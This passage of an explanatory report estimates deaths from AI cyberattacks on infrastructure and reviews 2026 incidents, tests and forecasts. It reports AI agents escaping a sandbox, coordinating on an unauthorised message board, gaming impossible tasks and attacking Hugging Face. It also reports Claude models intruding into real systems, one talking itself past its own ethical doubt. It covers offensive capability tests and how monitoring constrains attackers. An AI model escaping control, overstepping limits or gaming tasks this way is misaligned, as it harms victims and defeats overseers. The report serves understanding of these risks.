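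The law also requires the model to have contributed in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with making or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. An AI agent that blacked out a city by itself could qualify, but a blackout caused by hackers using a chatbot's advice might not, even if it killed just as many people.

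Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divided cases in which people lose control of an AI into three levels, using economic impact as a stand-in for severity. The lowest level, "deviation", covers events below a cost threshold that the US government uses for national emergencies. The highest, "strict" loss of control, means extinction. A blackout that killed 6,000 people and a famine that killed 80 million could both fall in the middle level if people eventually regained control. Cost can also understate severity at the lower end, because a failure of emergency calls might kill dozens of people and cost very little.

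A different weakness of California's threshold is that the law doesn't specify how to count deaths that nobody has individually linked to an incident. If an AI agent caused a blackout like New York's in 2003, the official count of six deaths would be well below the threshold, but the later estimate of about 90 would far exceed it.

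## Tests, incidents and forecasts of AI attacks on infrastructure

The death tolls estimated so far assume that somebody causes a large disruption. During tests run by companies or governments in 2026, AI agents broke into several real organisations, took over a well-protected test network and moved a robotic arm in a laboratory copy of a factory. No agent is known to have blacked out a city or stopped emergency calls by itself, and security specialists disagree about how soon one could.

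### Amodei's warning

In his September essay, Amodei imagined a swarm of agents more capable than the one that had broken into Hugging Face but about as misaligned, meaning as prone to pursue aims its makers didn't intend. He feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, using a "persistent botnet", and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He expected the damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards. His reasons were the Hugging Face intrusion and the pace of progress, which he thinks has increased sharply since the summer because AI now helps to build its successors.

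The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right. It may be hard to tell even afterwards, because he wrote only about what a swarm could do and gave no probability.

He also gave no number of deaths, and the damage figure is a poor basis for estimating one. GovAI's blackout scenario has $100 billion of damage and about 6,300 deaths. At that ratio, $300 billion of damage would mean about 19,000 deaths, but only if power cuts caused the damage. The NotPetya malware of 2017 cost about $10 billion, according to *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul about a Financial Times analysis. The same ratio would give about 630 deaths, but no deaths appear to be publicly linked to NotPetya.

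Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic, according to RMF24's *Rój AI może przejąć kontrolę nad całym internetem*. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, thinks Amodei tends to exaggerate but still finds the prospect alarming, and argues that he should halt his company's most advanced research if he believes his own warning. Anthropic's possible commercial motive is a good reason to look for evidence from outside the company. There is quite a lot, including the most serious incident, which involved OpenAI's models, and the hardest test, which a British government body ran.

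### The intrusion into Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI tested them in a sandbox, a group of computers that was supposed to have no internet connection. It switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The models got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some.

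The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. The agents were trying to get a high score on the test and looked for solutions on Hugging Face. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said that roughly 200 of the tasks were impossible, and that the agents got round the rules instead of failing.

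Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that some agents objected to parts of the work on ethical grounds, but others carried on in their place. When an attacker relies on people, one of them may stop the attack by refusing and calling the police. An agent's refusal offers much less protection if another agent in the swarm can take over the job and nobody is watching.

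Nobody monitored the agents closely enough at first. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents had reached the internet, and that the company later admitted early signals could have triggered a faster response. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI, which was running the agents, detected the unusual activity three days later.

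The agents downloaded source code and reached a limited amount of private data. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the attack "GPT's first felony" in an interview with DT Next. Engadget was more reassuring, saying that safeguards failed in a research set-up with limited protections and that the incident doesn't mean agents are about to take over everything. Both descriptions fit the facts. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company without any person telling them to, which is the part of Amodei's scenario that used to sound most like fiction. But they fully controlled only one server, which is far short of the whole internet.

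### Three more intrusions, by Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude got into the systems of real organisations, three in total.

Anthropic had told these models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with a company that helped run the tests, so they reached real systems without breaking out of anything. They mostly mistook those systems for part of the exercise and got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

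The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data and carried on after recognising in its written reasoning that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before the hosting website automatically removed it. It had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if this were the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The third, a newer research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging but warns against drawing conclusions from three cases.

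Claude Mythos 5 also ran into the practical obstacles that sceptics expect. It needed an email address to publish the package, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to get money to buy a number but failed. After this delay, it found a free email service that didn't require a number and was able to continue.

The two victims Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything. If that is typical, other intrusions by AI agents may have gone undiscovered, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence that such intrusions are rare.

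### The British test on a simulated company

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional research company. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The designers hadn't deliberately left a way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without help.

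| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post reports a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably its fastest run. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would have about a one-in-20 chance of the same result. But the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion a few months earlier, is far too large to be luck.

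The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no security staff to respond to an alarm. A set-up mistake also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details. AISI plans to test separately whether models can get in from outside. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

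Haigh also said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget or a human helper might improve them. The most important limitation is probably that the test had no defenders. Fifteen hours is plenty of time for an alert security team to notice an intruder and disconnect the affected computers, but a less alert organisation might not notice, like the two that learned of their intrusions from Anthropic.

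These results support Amodei's view of how fast AI is progressing more than his view of how large the danger is. In April AISI was testing a Claude model on a small, weakly defended network. By December two models had beaten a much harder one, and AISI saw no evidence that the improvement would slow down. But the simulated company was a single target, and the models only had to gain control of it. They didn't have to shut anything down or keep it offline while engineers tried to repair it.

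### Tests on industrial equipment

An AI would have to control physical equipment to cut off power or poison a water supply. The American consultancy Booz Allen built a laboratory version of a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm, and gave AI models eight attack goals. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight. In one run, a model broke into the network and was acting inside the part that controls machinery just over 16 minutes later. In the last test, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it after a person gave the permission the rules required.

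Some protections worked for a while. One controller rejected a stop command, and a setting on the equipment prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often found another way, mainly by using default passwords and the equipment's normal functions. A skilled engineer might do the same, but a single run did work that used to take several specialists days.

This matters for GovAI's estimate of how hard it would be to leave 100 million people without power. Van der Merwe thought the main difficulty was organising people with different skills, which is easier with a model that combines those skills. Attackers would still need to hit dozens or hundreds of different targets at about the same time and stop engineers from restoring the power. Researchers can't test either of these on a plant in a laboratory.

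The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems, which is easier than carrying them out. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) did so in 36.2%. Frenos had asked for the plans and supplied the information, although the headline suggests that the models plotted on their own initiative. Some plans left out important steps or assumed access that the attacker wouldn't have.

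A real attack in Mexico got about as far. The attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several government organisations and identify a possible way into a water utility's equipment. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls. Other attacks have caused physical disruption without known help from AI. One kept a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days.

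### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software makers can fix a flaw only if they know about it, so an attacker who finds one first has an advantage. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. POWER, a trade magazine for the electricity industry, reported that one had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such models could disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure.

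Anthropic gave a group of large technology companies access to Mythos, instead of selling it to the public, so that they could fix their software first. Later that month it was investigating a report that somebody had got unauthorised access to the model through one of its suppliers, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Restricting a model gives defenders a head start only as long as every company with access can keep intruders out.

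The same ability helps attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation, which supports much of the software that internet servers run on, said that Mythos Preview and similar models also write usable fixes. AI can also help spot intruders. Amazon's cloud business reports that it has cut the time its engineers spend analysing activity records from an average of six hours to seven minutes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that people misuse or build carelessly.

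A fix doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. A browser can update itself overnight, but grid operators often have to plan a shutdown, work with the manufacturer and get a regulator's approval, so fixes can take months or years to reach a substation. AI could therefore make office computers safer while making old industrial equipment more dangerous. The danger would be greater still with retired equipment and with flaws that the manufacturer no longer fixes. The hackers who overheated French freezers in October hardly needed to find flaws.

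Defenders who act too quickly can cause a small version of the disruption they are trying to prevent. Adevărul reports that American officials have linked the rush to update software to several recent outages, including those at Microsoft and in air traffic control. The causes that later emerged were more specific, and it isn't clear how much the rush contributed to them. But the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 began with an update from a security company, and organisations that took websites offline to fix the PHP flaws also interrupted their own services.

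Recovery may affect the number of deaths more than prevention does. Haigh advises organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, and to make sure they can isolate and restore damaged systems while essential services continue. If better tools shortened GovAI's blackout from seven days to two, estimated deaths at the New York rate would fall from 6,300 to 1,800, even though the attack had succeeded.

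### What attackers are doing now

Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, counted about 7,100 cases of cyber extortion in 2025, up from 1,500 in 2020. It counted about 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. Charl van der Walt, who leads its research, said that none of the incidents his team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI.

If the team had examined all 7,500 and could always tell whether a person or a program chose each step, the true share of fully automated attacks would probably be below one in 2,500. But investigators don't always have enough evidence to tell. A count of extortion cases would also have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they didn't ask for money.

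Criminals have little reason to use the most advanced methods while simple ones work. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who helped stop WannaCry, says criminals won't spend money on unknown software flaws if they can trick someone into giving them a password. He makes an exception for China, Russia and the United States, which he thinks are saving their best tools for later.

Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, believes that talk of AI acting on its own distracts from attacks already happening. He agrees with Amodei that people will die, but for different reasons. Human attackers have spent years learning how power grids and factories work, and AI can help them use that knowledge against more targets, so Lee thinks it is safe to predict deaths from cyberattacks on operational technology. His company sells protection against such attacks, but his argument fits the evidence well. The Mexican attacker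 was a person using AI, and the models in Booz Allen's laboratory mostly sped up work that engineers could already do.

Ciaran Martin, the former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, worries about an accident. In his reasonable worst case, an attack that uses some AI, but isn't necessarily fully automated, gets out of control and spreads around the world like a much stronger WannaCry or NotPetya. Hospitals turn ambulances away and shops can't take payments. If the attack took one in ten American hospitals offline for a week, those outages would cause about 175 to 195 extra deaths among Medicare patients, according to the earlier estimate.

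### Whether an AI would break the internet it runs on

Critics of Amodei's scenario doubt that a swarm could take over the internet, let alone shut it down. Numa Dhamani of iVerify told Sabin that it would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched". Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, replied in effect that nobody would need to take over every network, because agents that got into a few widely used software suppliers could affect the whole world. CrowdStrike's faulty update suggests he is right about disruption, though not necessarily about lasting control.

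Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute (not the Lee at Dragos) calls the swarm's need for computing power a "leash". The provider of a commercial model can watch for attacks and cut off the attacker. An attacker who uses an open-weight model avoids this but has to pay for the computers. Anthropic has already seen malicious users switch to open-weight models after Claude's safeguards hindered them.

Monitoring probably limits attackers more than cost does. If every target were like Zero Energy, attacking 10,000 of them with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $1.7 million, which a government or a successful criminal gang could afford. Frenos's results suggest that open-weight models are still much worse at planning attacks on industrial systems, so attackers who use them to avoid monitoring currently have to accept a weaker model. That protection will shrink if open-weight models catch up.

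An AI that wanted to keep running would have a good reason not to break the internet it depends on. This reason applies most strongly to a long, worldwide failure and much less to a regional one. The Optus failure blocked emergency calls in parts of Australia while data centres everywhere else kept working, so an agent running on the other side of the world would have lost nothing. An attacker could also use AI to write ordinary malware, which would keep spreading after the AI had stopped, since malware can do damage without AI, as NotPetya did.

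The argument also assumes that agents value their own survival and understand what they depend on. Amodei writes that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. OpenAI's agents also damaged their own infrastructure on a small scale. In early July, before they reached Hugging Face, they caused an outage in an internal system they had been using as their message board, apparently by using it too heavily, and OpenAI had to rebuild it.

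Even so, a swarm that disabled itself after a day would probably kill far fewer people than one that kept going. If it stopped hospital computers and emergency calls for 100 million people but left the power on, the earlier estimate of 2,450 deaths in a week would fall to 350 for one day. The early shutdown would help less if the swarm had physically damaged equipment such as transformers, which would stay broken after the software stopped.

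### What the forecasters predict

The forecasts about infrastructure rest on different kinds of evidence, and none of them includes a number of deaths.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | By September 2027, a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet | The Hugging Face intrusion and faster AI progress |
| Robert Lee, Dragos | Attacks on operational technology will kill people (no date) | Earlier attacks, weak protection and attackers' growing knowledge |
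| Ciaran Martin, formerly of the National Cyber Security Centre | The worst reasonable case is a runaway attack that spreads worldwide | WannaCry and NotPetya |
| Nikesh Arora, Palo Alto Networks | Within months of April 2026, anyone with a credit card and computing power could mount a sophisticated attack | The abilities of Claude Mythos Preview |

Lee's forecast is the closest to what has already happened. People have attacked water systems, power grids and a chemical plant's safety system, and one death would be enough to prove him right. Amodei's forecast is the furthest from what has happened, because agents would have to go from controlling one of Hugging Face's servers to controlling machines everywhere, and keep control while people tried to remove them. Recent tests make rapid improvement believable, but they don't show how well agents would do against thousands of defenders who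 had disconnected their networks and were using AI themselves.

People also give odds for much larger disasters. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Musk has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 20%, Amodei at 10% to 25%, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said 10% to 20%, but added that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". The estimates aren't directly comparable, because some of these people mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. No one can use them to calculate the chance of a blackout or an internet failure either, because most of the imagined catastrophes involve something else, such as a biological weapon.

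A more useful forecast would give a yearly probability for an event of a definite size. If GovAI's blackout had a 1% chance each year, it would cause an average of 63 deaths a year at the New York rate, or 630 if the chance were 10%. The tests have made the 1% figure harder to dismiss, but they can't show which probability is closer to the truth, because they measure what a model can do to one network, not how often somebody will try to attack hundreds of networks.
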